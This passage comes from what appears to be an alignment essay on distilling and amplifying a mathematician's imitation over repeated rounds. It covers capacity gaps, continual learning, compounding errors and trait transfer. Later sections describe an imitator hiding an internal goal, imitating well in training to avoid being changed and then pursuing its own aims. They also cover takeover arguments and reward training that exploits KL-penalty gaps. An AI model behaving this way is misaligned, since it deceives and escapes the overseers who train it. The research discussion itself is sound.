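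A better teacher lowers the first term but raises *g*. Busbridge and colleagues found that as teachers improved, their students' predictions always moved further from the teachers'. The students still improved at first, but past some point a stronger teacher produced a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In the simple model of the loop, *d*, the ability lost in each distillation, therefore grows as the teacher gets stronger. A student of fixed size can then lose more in a later round than the amplification added.

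Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on text, which always caught up once the student had enough data or computation. If the engineers had to train a teacher from scratch for just one student, they would do better to train the student directly on text. This doesn't carry over to Hana's team, because the team's output is the only source of better answers for the student to learn from. The teachers in the study were also single networks, so the results don't show how hard a team is to copy.

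Experiments on mathematical reasoning show a similar pattern. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students on solutions to 7,500 problems. In one comparison, the students learned from either long, reflective solutions or short ones, written by two different models of the same size. In another, they learned from either a 72-billion-parameter teacher or a 3-billion-parameter one. The average scores on five mathematics tests, for students from the Qwen2.5 family, were:

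| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Small students did better with short solutions, and the two smallest also did better with the weaker teacher. The largest student scored almost 14 points higher with long solutions than with short ones. A small model that already specialised in mathematics lost less from long solutions than a general model of the same size, so a student's knowledge matters as well as its size. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

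Li and colleagues had compared the trained students only with each other. Kajitsuka and colleagues then added each student's score before distillation and found that most of the training had made the students worse, so the table partly compares how much the training harmed each student. They leave the cause open. The students may have forgotten things they already knew, or the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the material the students first learned from.

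For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues picked 15 difficult language and logic puzzle tasks on which the teachers were ahead by more than 30 percentage points on average. They also let each teacher contribute every example it had solved correctly, not just those that both teachers had solved. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, distillation now helped consistently on 11 tasks, eight of which showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared long solutions with short ones, it helped consistently on 10 tasks, only two of which showed such signs. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students were as good or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Most of these results come from single training runs with small test sets, so the counts are rough.

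Together, the two papers suggest that the engineers should check whether the student improves on what it could already do before worrying about whether the team is too strong for it. A student that starts far behind the team has much to gain, but one built on a capable base model could lose skills by copying the team's style.

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) blended a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, in six proportions, and used the blends to teach students with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Across three pairs of teachers and three students, the student scored below its untrained version in 41 of 54 results. The students had learned to imitate long reasoning, including words such as "wait" and "recheck". Kim and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one part of the change that training made to the weights,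 which covered roughly a third to a half of the directions in which the weights had moved. Removing that part largely stopped the students from writing that way. Adding it at double strength to a student that had learned from brief answers brought the hesitant words back, but that student rarely finished a solution.

Long reasoning explains at most part of the decline, because students of the purely brief teacher also fell below their starting level in six of nine cases. Kim and colleagues also used only problems that the brief teacher could solve, so the long solutions were longer than necessary. Still, the students copied the style of careful reasoning without becoming more accurate.

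These students could all write out their reasoning. Attempts to make models reason internally have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues prove that, for parity, a model can do this without losing anything. But on school mathematics, *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that methods which replace written steps with internal ones still do worse than written reasoning. In the models that failed, the internal steps no longer encoded operators such as plus and minus. Without these, a student can't do even a short calculation, so it couldn't reproduce a year of Hana's work.

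These experiments show that distillation can lose a great deal even when the teacher is a single model. None of them tested a student of the largest size available in 2026, or a teacher made of many cooperating copies. No one has yet measured how much a large student would lose when copying such a team.

### Asking less of the student

If the whole team is too complex for one student to learn, the engineers can distil parts of it. In the six-level tree with 1,111,111 calls, a copy two levels above the bottom and everyone below her account for 111 calls. If a student can learn to do the work of those 111 in one call, the tree shrinks to 11,111 calls, about a hundredth of the original number, and the student has to learn only two levels of division instead of six. The engineers still have to run the rest of the tree for every question, though, and the student's mistakes pass upward as a copy's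 would.

Distilling each role separately is safer still. One student could learn to divide problems, another to check lemmas and another to combine answers. The training examples are then short and the intermediate results are visible, as in the version of parity that gradient descent could learn. But the system still makes the same number of calls, so it saves compute only if each call uses less.

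The engineers could also let the student think for longer. The theorems on written reasoning show that a transformer can solve any problem in P with a polynomial number of steps, so a student with a large enough budget could do the team's work, but it would have to write most of that work out in order. If each call takes an hour, the six-level tree finishes in seven hours when the calls within each level run in parallel. A student working through the same calls one at a time, at the same speed, would need 127 years. Longer thinking works well when the team's work was mostly serial, or when the student has learned to skip most of it.

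Reasoning might take less compute if a model did the steps internally instead of writing them out. Some models do this by running the same layers repeatedly before they produce a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such models can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of steps, and strictly more when the number of steps grows only logarithmically. Internal reasoning has given weak results in practice, which suggests that the obstacle is training rather than the lack of a suitable model. Moving the steps inside the model also leaves engineers with less to read when they want to know how it reached an answer.

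The most direct way to reduce the demands on the student is to narrow the range of questions. Reversing the scramble was easy for 20-bit numbers but hopeless for 64-bit ones. Similarly, a student that handled only one branch of Hana's field could amortise work that would never fit if it had to cover all of mathematics. But the next team could use that student only for questions in that branch, and an open conjecture may well raise questions outside it.

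The engineers could keep the full scope by having the narrow student send hard questions to the team. If the student uses 1 unit of compute per question, the team uses 21, and the student sends one question in ten to the team, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3.1 units, about a seventh of what the team alone would use. But the student has to identify which questions are too hard for it. The student that had learned the quick test for primes would have answered the question about 341 itself, with no sign of an error.

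## Can a distilled imitation keep learning?

After a year of work on her conjecture, Hana thinks with concepts she didn't have at the start, and steps that once took her a week take a minute. Her sideload learned from recordings of that year, but its weights stopped changing when training ended. If the engineers let it work for another year, it would accumulate notes without changing its weights.

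Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitation can't get around this. He thinks engineers can copy a person as she is today, and copy her again after a month of studying a new subject, but can't copy the process that took her from one state to the other. If he is right, the first distillation loses much of what made Hana worth copying, and the later rounds start without it. He had already raised this objection to Cole Wyeth's plan to alternate amplification and distillation, and the two argued about it at length.

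Continual learning here means lasting gains in knowledge and skill while a system works. Byrnes's standard examples are AlphaZero during its training and the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. Each has one rule for choosing the next action and another that permanently changes its weights, so it gets better the longer it runs, even at things nobody has shown it. He believes human brains learn in broadly the same way. Keeping track of a user's name or a file's location doesn't count for him, because it adds information but not a new way of thinking.

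### Copying a learner with fixed weights

Suppose engineers record a deep Q network as it learns the game Breakout. The network estimates how many points each move will eventually lead to, and keeps adjusting its weights to make these estimates more accurate. The engineers train a transformer to predict the network's moves during the first million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. The original network would have kept improving for another ten million moves, but Byrnes says the transformer would not.

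To keep up, the transformer would have to compute how the other network's weights would have changed, and then what the changed network would play. It would have to do this in its activations, the temporary numbers it produces while processing its input, because nothing else in it can change.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could keep learning. It would search every possible program and keep the ones that fit the recordings. One of those programs is the deep Q network together with its training code, so the imitator would settle on that program and go on learning as it does. Training a transformer, however, searches only among transformers and ends with the one that fits the recordings most closely. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps do is to run them on weights that change, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather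 than imitating it.

A transformer can do small amounts of learning in its activations. Byrnes cites work by von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how a transformer reading examples can imitate a few steps of weight updates. A commenter pointed out that the number of layers limits how many of these steps can run in sequence in a single pass. If each of a hundred layers did one update, the transformer would do a hundred updates per pass, 10,000 times fewer than a million.

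Byrnes adds that 10,000 passes of written reasoning wouldn't change his conclusion. They would if only the number of layers mattered, since 10,000 passes through a hundred layers make a million sequential steps. His argument therefore has to rest on how little information moves between passes. The first layer of each pass gets only one new word from the previous pass, which is a narrow channel for changes to a large network's weights.

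### Continuing AlphaZero's progress

In Byrnes's sharper test, AlphaZero trains itself at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about a grandmaster's level, and then stops. Engineers train a transformer on the whole history, using copies of AlphaZero saved at every level along the way. The transformer must then continue improving to 3500 with no weight updates or practice games, whereas AlphaZero could get there by playing millions more games. A player rated 1,000 points above another should score about 316 points in every 317 games between them.

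Both agree that a transformer could copy the 2500-rated player, but they disagree about whether it could use the history to learn how to improve. Byrnes puts such improvement in the same category as a person going from a confused grasp of a new field to expertise over months.

Wyeth first called the claim that this would work "certainly false". When he realised that Byrnes also meant future imitation learners, he changed his answer to yes, provided that the imitator could use the chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. These conditions allow the practice that the test forbids, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as imitation.

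The essayist Gwern objected that Byrnes overrates the difficulty of putting search into a language model, and described how a model could write out a search in Go as text. A Go board has 361 points, so the model can write a position and a value estimate for every point in about 720 numbers. It then writes the boards that would follow its 14 most promising moves, and the boards after 14 replies to each, for a total of 210. At 750 tokens each, these boards take nearly 160,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token context. The model works back from the furthest boards to correct its first estimates, then rewrites the original board with the better ones. It repeats this from position to position and game to game, without a separate search program.

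Gwern's scheme is a good argument that search needs no special machinery, but it also trains the model on each improved board, which changes the weights. Byrnes therefore had little to object to, since he had claimed only that some system has to update the weights, not that learning requires AlphaZero's kind of search.

Researchers have tried to imitate learning itself. In "algorithm distillation", which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, a transformer trains on records of other programs learning. Byrnes thinks this work confuses learning a good strategy with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak spot can then beat the boss in minutes, but has learned only the weak spot.

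A commenter pointed Byrnes to a paper in which the student improved much faster than its teacher. But the student had probably trained on later parts of the teacher's history than the graph showed, and the commenter conceded the point. A fair test would cut off the training history well before the teacher stops improving, then check whether the student goes beyond anything in that data. Byrnes knows of no paper that reports this.

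One very small experiment points the other way. Another commenter trained a network that carries a state from step to step to imitate an algorithm for choosing among slot machines. He trained it on 50 steps and reported that the copy kept learning until step 100. The algorithm only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how well each has paid. So a copied learning rule may keep working beyond the length of its training when everything it has to remember fits in a few numbers, but a year of mathematics requires remembering far more.

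### A textbook on an unknown subject

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, engineers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, the text it can consult as it writes. Byrnes strongly expects that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further, but nobody has run the experiment.

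His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand an explanation of eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, without knowing what a matrix does to a vector. A student's mind changes as she works through the book, but the model's weights stay the same. For each word it writes, the model has to rebuild the whole chain of concepts within a fixed number of layers. Byrnes doesn't think notes would help, because the model would have to process them just as it does the textbook.

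A commenter replied that notes and stored activations can carry a new concept forward, taking the place of changes to the weights. A language model keeps the activations it computed for earlier text and can use them when processing later text. For example, the model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation. When it processes that explanation, its early layers can form a compact representation of the idea, perhaps at the final full stop. Later passes can look the idea up there without deriving it again. The model can then use the stored idea to explain matrix multiplication, and build up to eigenvectors in the same way.

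Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations, so if any text could make the model understand, theirs should. The commenter thought that the best text for the model might differ from the best text for a student, and that training with reward could teach the model to write for its own early layers, try several explanations and notice which ones had failed. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the method could be very inefficient. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, because the training data already covers well-developed fields such as statistics and computer science.

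Theorems on written reasoning support the commenter's view of what is possible, since they show that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any program, including one that trains another network. Byrnes accepts this, but says that a model could follow such a program without understanding what the program was learning. His claim is about what training will produce in practice. In the parity problem, for example, a suitable model exists, but gradient descent has almost no chance of finding it.

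His prediction is therefore empirical, and his evidence for it is indirect. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models are more likely to fail on private code with many unusual, interlocking parts. He also observed that mathematicians had not yet seen models invent useful new conceptual frames. Such observations go out of date quickly. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's overview of the field, notes that language models have recently appeared to reach new insights, even if a mathematician would learn a new area more efficiently.

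The textbook problem resembles Yudkowsky's objection to HCH, except that his copies could at least learn algebra in their one day, while a frozen model's weights don't change. HCH depends on notes that can teach new concepts to fresh copies, and Byrnes doubts that such notes would work on language models.

### Imitating the way a person learns

Wyeth's main reply is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He doesn't expect a frozen model with a long context to do this. He has often argued that in-context learning is not enough, though he says this view has made his predictions worse. He now leans toward thinking that occasional fine-tuning or distillation of a model's own reasoning would be enough for continual learning. For the imitation of a person, he wants a system that keeps updating itself as it works, with imitation as its only training objective.

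In symbols, let *w* be the weights that change while the imitator works, and let θ be the settings that determine how they change. In each situation *x*, the imitator chooses an action *a* with probability *p*(*a*|*x*, *w*), then applies an update rule U:

*w* ← U(*w*, *x*, *a*; θ).

Ordinary imitation learning finds a good *w* and freezes it. Here the engineers would adjust θ until the imitator's actions, which change as it learns, match Hana's over her whole year. They would then freeze θ and let *w* keep changing.

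For example, Hana's confidence in an approach might start at 0.50, rise to 0.60 after one success and reach 0.68 after a second. In one family of rules, each success closes a fraction θ of the remaining distance to 1. The first success gives 0.50 + θ × 0.50 = 0.60, so θ is 0.2, and the second fits the same value, because 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68. With this θ, the rule predicts a confidence of 0.95 after ten successes, although the record contains only two. A model that had learned one fixed confidence from the same record would stay near the average, 0.59.

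Byrnes and Wyeth came closest to agreement on this picture. Byrnes described it as a parametrised family of learning algorithms, from which imitation picks the one that matches the person, and he agreed that this could work in principle. Wyeth accepted the description, and agreed that engineers would need a very good continual-learning algorithm before imitation could fit it to anyone. (Byrnes then asked why anyone with such a copy wouldn't simply run a great many of them at high speed.)

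It is unclear whether engineers could build such a family, because it would have to include something close to human learning, which nobody knows how to write down. The search would also take a lot of computation, since each candidate must learn from part of Hana's record before the engineers can score it. According to Byrnes, even ambitious searches for learning algorithms choose among options that about 100 bits can specify, roughly the information in a dozen characters of text. The source code of a learning algorithm contains far more.

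The engineers also have only one year of recordings from one person, Hana. They could fit θ to thousands of people learning different subjects and then adjust it to her, but the result might reflect how people in general learn more than how she does. Researchers already train systems to find learning rules, which they call metalearning, and *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) applies it to continual learning. Byrnes doubts that this route will work for large-scale learning either.

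It would be easier to start with an imitation and let it keep learning from another signal, such as reward. Byrnes agrees that this could restore the missing ability, but the system would no longer be a pure imitation, and any safety argument that relied on imitation would no longer hold. In his example, a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts soon stops being kind if it then learns to raise its score. Wyeth avoids this by keeping imitation as the sole objective, which leaves him with the harder engineering problem.

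### Storing documents in the weights

Engineers have ways to give a language model new material after its main training. An old worry about them was that a network loses earlier skills when it learns new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that large pretrained models suffer much less from this, and sees the greater weakness in cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better because of it. The overview describes several methods that help, each with a limit:

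| Method | Where the new material goes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieved documents | Into the context, as text | The context can hold only so much |
| Compressed activations | Into the context, in place of a longer text | The context can hold only so much |
| Training on conclusions the model has drawn from the material | Into the weights | Engineers can't train on unlimited generated text |
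| Context distillation | Into the weights | Engineers can't distil every context |

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in view. This usually takes a separate training run for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replace that run with a second network, called a hypernetwork, which takes in a document and outputs a change to the model's weights in less than a second. The change is a LoRA adapter, a compact correction that turns a table of weights W into

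W′ = W + αBA,

where α is a number that scales the correction. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the adapter needs only 64,000.

A commenter disagreed with Byrnes, citing this method as a sign that language models may not be inherently disadvantaged in continual learning. Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not the kind of learning he meant. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* compares the two methods in its title to long-term memory for facts and quick adaptation to new tasks.

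The tests fit that description. In one, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text and asked the model for it without showing it the text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but the model's answers stayed almost perfect for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, far more than the model could read at once. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model without the passage achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage. Charakorn and colleagues said in a conference presentation that the main training run used 20 million documents with five question-and-answer pairs each.

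*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a model with 284 billion parameters. The model had to predict each token in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens from the tokens before it. It was right 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without, so the adapter closed nearly three fifths of the gap to perfect recall. The paper also describes LatentSkill, which turned written instructions for software agents into adapters that worked better than the same instructions in the prompt. This is closer to learning a skill, but somebody had already worked out the skill and written it down.

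These results are some evidence against Byrnes's claim that engineers have to run the learning steps to know their outcome, because the hypernetwork approximates the result of a training run in a single pass. But it replaces only a short run on one document, while Byrnes is talking about millions of steps that build on each other.

Doc-to-LoRA's design also limits how much it could help with the linear algebra test. Its teacher is the original model with the document in its context, so if that model can't interpret the textbook correctly, the training reproduces its errors. Devine and colleagues train on the correct text instead, which removes this weakness. In both systems, though, an unchanged base model processes all the text and the hypernetwork converts each chunk separately, so what the adapter stores from chapter one doesn't help the model process chapter ten.

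Engineers could change this by installing the adapter for chapter one before the model reads chapter two, and so on through the book. If the model then solved problems that went beyond the book, Byrnes's position would look much weaker. The published tests of recall and comprehension don't show whether the model would solve such problems, and they don't measure learning over weeks.

Some deployed models do learn for longer. Cursor, which makes programming software, has used reward to retrain its Composer model on users' coding sessions, updating it as often as every five hours. This shows that a company can keep changing a deployed model's weights, but not that the model gains new concepts as a person would. The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* still describes continual learning as a capability that language models mostly lack so far.

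### Imitation and AI in general

Byrnes holds several views that could turn out right or wrong separately:

| Claim | Byrnes's view | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation can't teach a frozen model to keep learning | Agrees | A student that keeps improving beyond its teacher's recorded history |
| Reward can't teach a frozen model to do so either | Agrees | The same result in a model trained with reward |
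| Text in the context can't replace changed weights when the concepts are new | Agrees | Success on the linear algebra test |
| A closed group of language models can't invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights | Agrees, but treats it as a separate question | A self-training loop that keeps producing such concepts |
| No AI can keep learning | Rejects | AlphaZero's training |

He expects that someone will eventually write a learning algorithm that keeps improving an AI's weights while the AI works. AlphaZero learned without copying human games, and our ancestors invented language with nobody to imitate.

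If he is right, Hana's engineers have a competitive problem as well as a technical one, because other developers' systems could keep learning while her sideload could not. Wyeth argued that AI becomes dangerous only once it can handle really new situations, and he saw no reason for imitation to reach that point much later than other methods. Byrnes answered that other methods might reach it in a way that imitation can't.

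The pipeline has one way to change its weights, which is to train a new student at each distillation. What the team worked out and wrote down in one round can then be in the next student's weights. A commenter proposed a similar cycle for language models, which would learn for a few months in a context of ten million tokens, about as much as a teacher says in a year. Developers would then add the successful results to the next training run. With such a cycle, the engineers wouldn't have to copy how Hana learns, as long as each round was short enough for the team to get by on notes.

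This brings the dispute to the fourth claim in the table, on which Byrnes says time will tell. The self-training loops on mathematics and code mostly levelled off after a few rounds, and the engineers have no automatic way to check whether a new definition is worth building on. Much of what Hana learned in her year was how to judge that.

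## Do aims and judgement survive repeated rounds?

Suppose each new student keeps 99% of what the engineers valued in Hana, such as her honesty about gaps in a proof and her sense of which problems are worth solving. After ten rounds, the last student has 0.99¹⁰ of it, or about 90%. If each student keeps only 95%, ten rounds leave about 60%.

The losses could also grow from round to round or be partly reversed, which this calculation leaves out. A student with slightly worse judgement will also divide problems slightly worse, so the next student learns from worse examples. If the loss starts at 1% and doubles every round, only 18% is left after seven rounds. But the real Hana could correct the students. If each round loses 5% and her corrections then restore half of what is missing, the share kept settles at about 95%.

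A single percentage also doesn't show what the student failed to copy from Hana. A student might agree with her in 99 cases out of 100 and differ only when admitting a mistake would end the project. Disagreeing in one case out of 100 wastes some time if the student has lost some of her taste in lemmas, but if it has lost some of her aims, that case may be the most important one.

### How errors grow during a long task

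Researchers have proved more about how an imitator's errors add up within a single task. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier proof that the imitator can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The total can exceed Tε because one mistake can take the imitator somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its training is little help.

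*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the extra factor of T with an imitator that never gets back on track. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it then loses all the remaining steps. With one mistake per thousand steps, the expected number of lost steps is:

| Length of task | Imitator recovers at once | Imitator never recovers |
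|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

Hana's sideload might go wrong by dropping a condition from a lemma. If her recordings contain few pages based on a false lemma, the sideload has little evidence of how she would notice the mistake.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, engineers let the imitator work by itself, then ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached. They add her answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can usually repair the damage in a few steps, u is small. But u can be as large as T when one wrong step can ruin the whole task, and the method may then bring no improvement.

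In the first round, these corrections take up Hana's time. In later rounds the engineers can get them from the amplified team, which can continue any page the student writes. But the team's corrections only make the student more like the team, which may already have become less like Hana. To stop errors from building up across rounds, somebody has to compare the students with her, and she has to be able to follow their work.

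Later theory is more encouraging about single tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitators trained with the −ln *p* penalty, as Hana's sideload would be. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and follows one rule throughout, the loss grows only in proportion to T, even without corrections. If the demonstrator chooses partly at random, as Hana does at her dead end, the loss can still unavoidably grow with T² unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The main results also assume that training could in principle find a perfect copy of the demonstrator. That is doubtful for Hana and may be false for her team, since a student of limited size may be unable to match the team.

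Imitation errors can compound faster in physical movement than in text. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, even in control systems that look harmless. When actions are discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this compounding in the continuous case. The engineers could borrow the idea by recording Hana in bad situations as well as good ones, for example after a colleague has planted an error in her notes.

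### Could an imitator have aims of its own?

The errors discussed so far have no particular direction. Some researchers fear that a strong imitator could contain a process that pursues a goal, which could differ from the demonstrator's.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation learning is unlikely to end in catastrophe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from any person, and training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from one.

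One commenter objected that nobody knows what people would do with total control, because nobody has had the chance. The objection is stronger in later rounds. The first sideload imitates a person in ordinary circumstances, but A₄ imitates a large team of fast copies with tools, and no human record shows how such a team behaves.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), AI safety researcher David Krueger worried that a good imitator would learn to plan, since people make decisions partly by planning, but probably not in exactly the same way. For example, a person may look only a limited number of steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Suppose Hana never plans more than a few months ahead, and every problem in her recordings took less time than that. A planner with no limit would have made the same choices on those problems, but faced with an open conjecture,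 it might decide to spend years acquiring computers first. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters, and noted that small mistakes in the imitation might be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator able to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. It has to explain all of its training data, and people's plans are visibly not optimal, even when they try hard. This is a good answer where the recordings include cases in which the two kinds of planner would act differently, but a weaker one where they don't. The engineers could check for such cases and add any that are missing by giving Hana problems where a longer view would lead to a different choice.

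Cohen and Hutter also restate and answer two arguments by Yudkowsky. The first, from 2008, is that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, so the predictor contains a process that makes these choices in pursuit of accuracy, and this process would try to take control of resources because they make most goals easier to reach. Cohen and Hutter answer that the process has only seen its choices affect one calculation, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else. It may know a great deal about the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but to plan a takeover it would also need a theory of how different choices would change the outside world, and nothing it has seen supports one.

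The second argument, from 2023, is that a system that can simulate a person planning how to reach a goal must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A planning routine takes a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan. If the imitator simulates Hana planning how to buy more computers, the routine may return a list of emails to send, but something must still send those emails for the purchase to happen.

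Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility in 2019, mainly for systems trained with reward. A planner inside the network might imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter object that some other part of the network must be working out what the human would do, while the planner only approves the result. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should put the planner's weights to better use. They say this isn't a knockdown argument, because it depends on how the network is built.

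Another of their replies depends on the limits of human ability. If an imitator treats its task as writing a story about an AI that conquers the world, they say, the story would be harmless because no human author knows a plan that would work. Amplification is meant to remove such limits, so the loop gradually weakens this defence even if every step of the imitation goes well.

### What the imitator can't rule out

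Cohen is also the first author of a less reassuring paper. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine a common way to keep a system trained with reward under control. Developers start from an imitator and penalise the system for moving away from it. If the imitator gives action *a* the probability *p*(*a*) and the new system gives it *q*(*a*), the penalty for a single choice, called the KL divergence, is

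Σ *q*(*a*) ln( *q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*) ).

This keeps the system close to the imitator, but not necessarily to the person. Suppose that Hana would never submit a proof without checking it. Her imitator was trained on a limited number of cases, so it assigns a 1% chance to her skipping the check. This doubt adds very little to its training loss, about 0.01 each time she does check. If a system trained with reward also skips the check 1% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from Hana is infinite, because it sometimes does what she never would. Similarly, each student in a chain could be very close to the one before by the measure used in training, while the last one does things that Hana would never do.

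Cohen and colleagues then prove that more data hardly helps. Their ideal imitator considers every program that fits the recordings and gives shorter ones more weight. Adding a clause to any program that predicts Hana well can make it do whatever earns the most reward after a certain kind of new event. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until that event, so the recordings can't distinguish them. If the clause adds 20 bits, the altered program gets at least 1/2²⁰ of the original's weight, or about a millionth.

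An imitator that only acts on its predictions would therefore behave this way about one time in a million. But reward training can make the behaviour certain with a total penalty of only about 20 bits, however long the system runs. More recordings make it only slightly harder to find an event that has never happened before, because the simplest such event gets more complex extremely slowly. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

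Picking the best of many attempts could have a similar effect. If the engineers ran a million attempts, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one showed the one-in-a-million behaviour. If that attempt scored highest, they would keep it and train the next student on it. So the paper matters for a loop that selects answers, but it doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who defend pure imitation. A narrow check, such as whether a formal proof is valid, leaves fewer ways to score well by doing something Hana wouldn't.

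The evidence from real models is modest. Cohen and colleagues found that Mixtral, an open language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that a system trained with reward on top of it exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose an imitator that asks the person for help whenever it is unsure what she would do. It has good theoretical guarantees, but nobody can run it yet. Wyeth, whose own plan relies on imitation, suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he claims only that some safe method should exist.

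### Which traits pass from teacher to student?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

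Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested when this happens. They had teachers produce 10,000 number lists per experiment, removed anything that wasn't a number, and trained students with LoRA adapters of different sizes. The size, called the rank, is the number of columns in B. They also varied the system prompt, the opening instruction that tells a model who it is. For a teacher that loved wolves, the percentage of the student's answers that mentioned wolves was:

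| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| "You are Qwen" | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Nief and colleagues report a rate of 8.9% before training. The preference transferred most strongly at intermediate adapter ranks and when the two prompts matched. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter. They found the effect in two families of open models but not in Llama 3.1. They couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had also found it, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

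Hana's engineers could avoid this particular channel by training all the weights, but the table also shows that a student's behaviour can depend heavily on its opening instruction. At rank 8, the student trained as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under one instruction and in fewer than 1% under another. If the engineers checked a student's aims in only one setting, they could miss a trait that dominates its behaviour in another. Reading the training data wouldn't have revealed the trait, because the data contained only numbers.

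The same fragility makes it risky to rely on good traits passing from teacher to student by themselves. Hana's care about gaps in a proof might not pass on at all, and Kim and colleagues found that a student can sound careful without being more accurate. A favourite animal is also much simpler than a mathematician's judgement, and Nief and colleagues tested only one step from teacher to student. The engineers therefore can't use those results to predict how Hana's aims would fare over ten rounds.

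### Does an aligned successor have to be a copy?

Wyeth has a more general theory of when aims survive. He divides it into claims of sufficiency, that a copy of someone's mind would share her aims, and of necessity, that nothing else would. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defines two strengths of each:

| Claim | What it means | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical upload cares at least a little about the original person | Confident that it is true |
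| Strong sufficiency | An upload can share the original's aims almost perfectly, and can even act purely for her | Roughly true of some people but not all |
| Weak necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter system with her aims unless it is built around an upload of her | Part of a broader position that he finds convincing, at least for himself |
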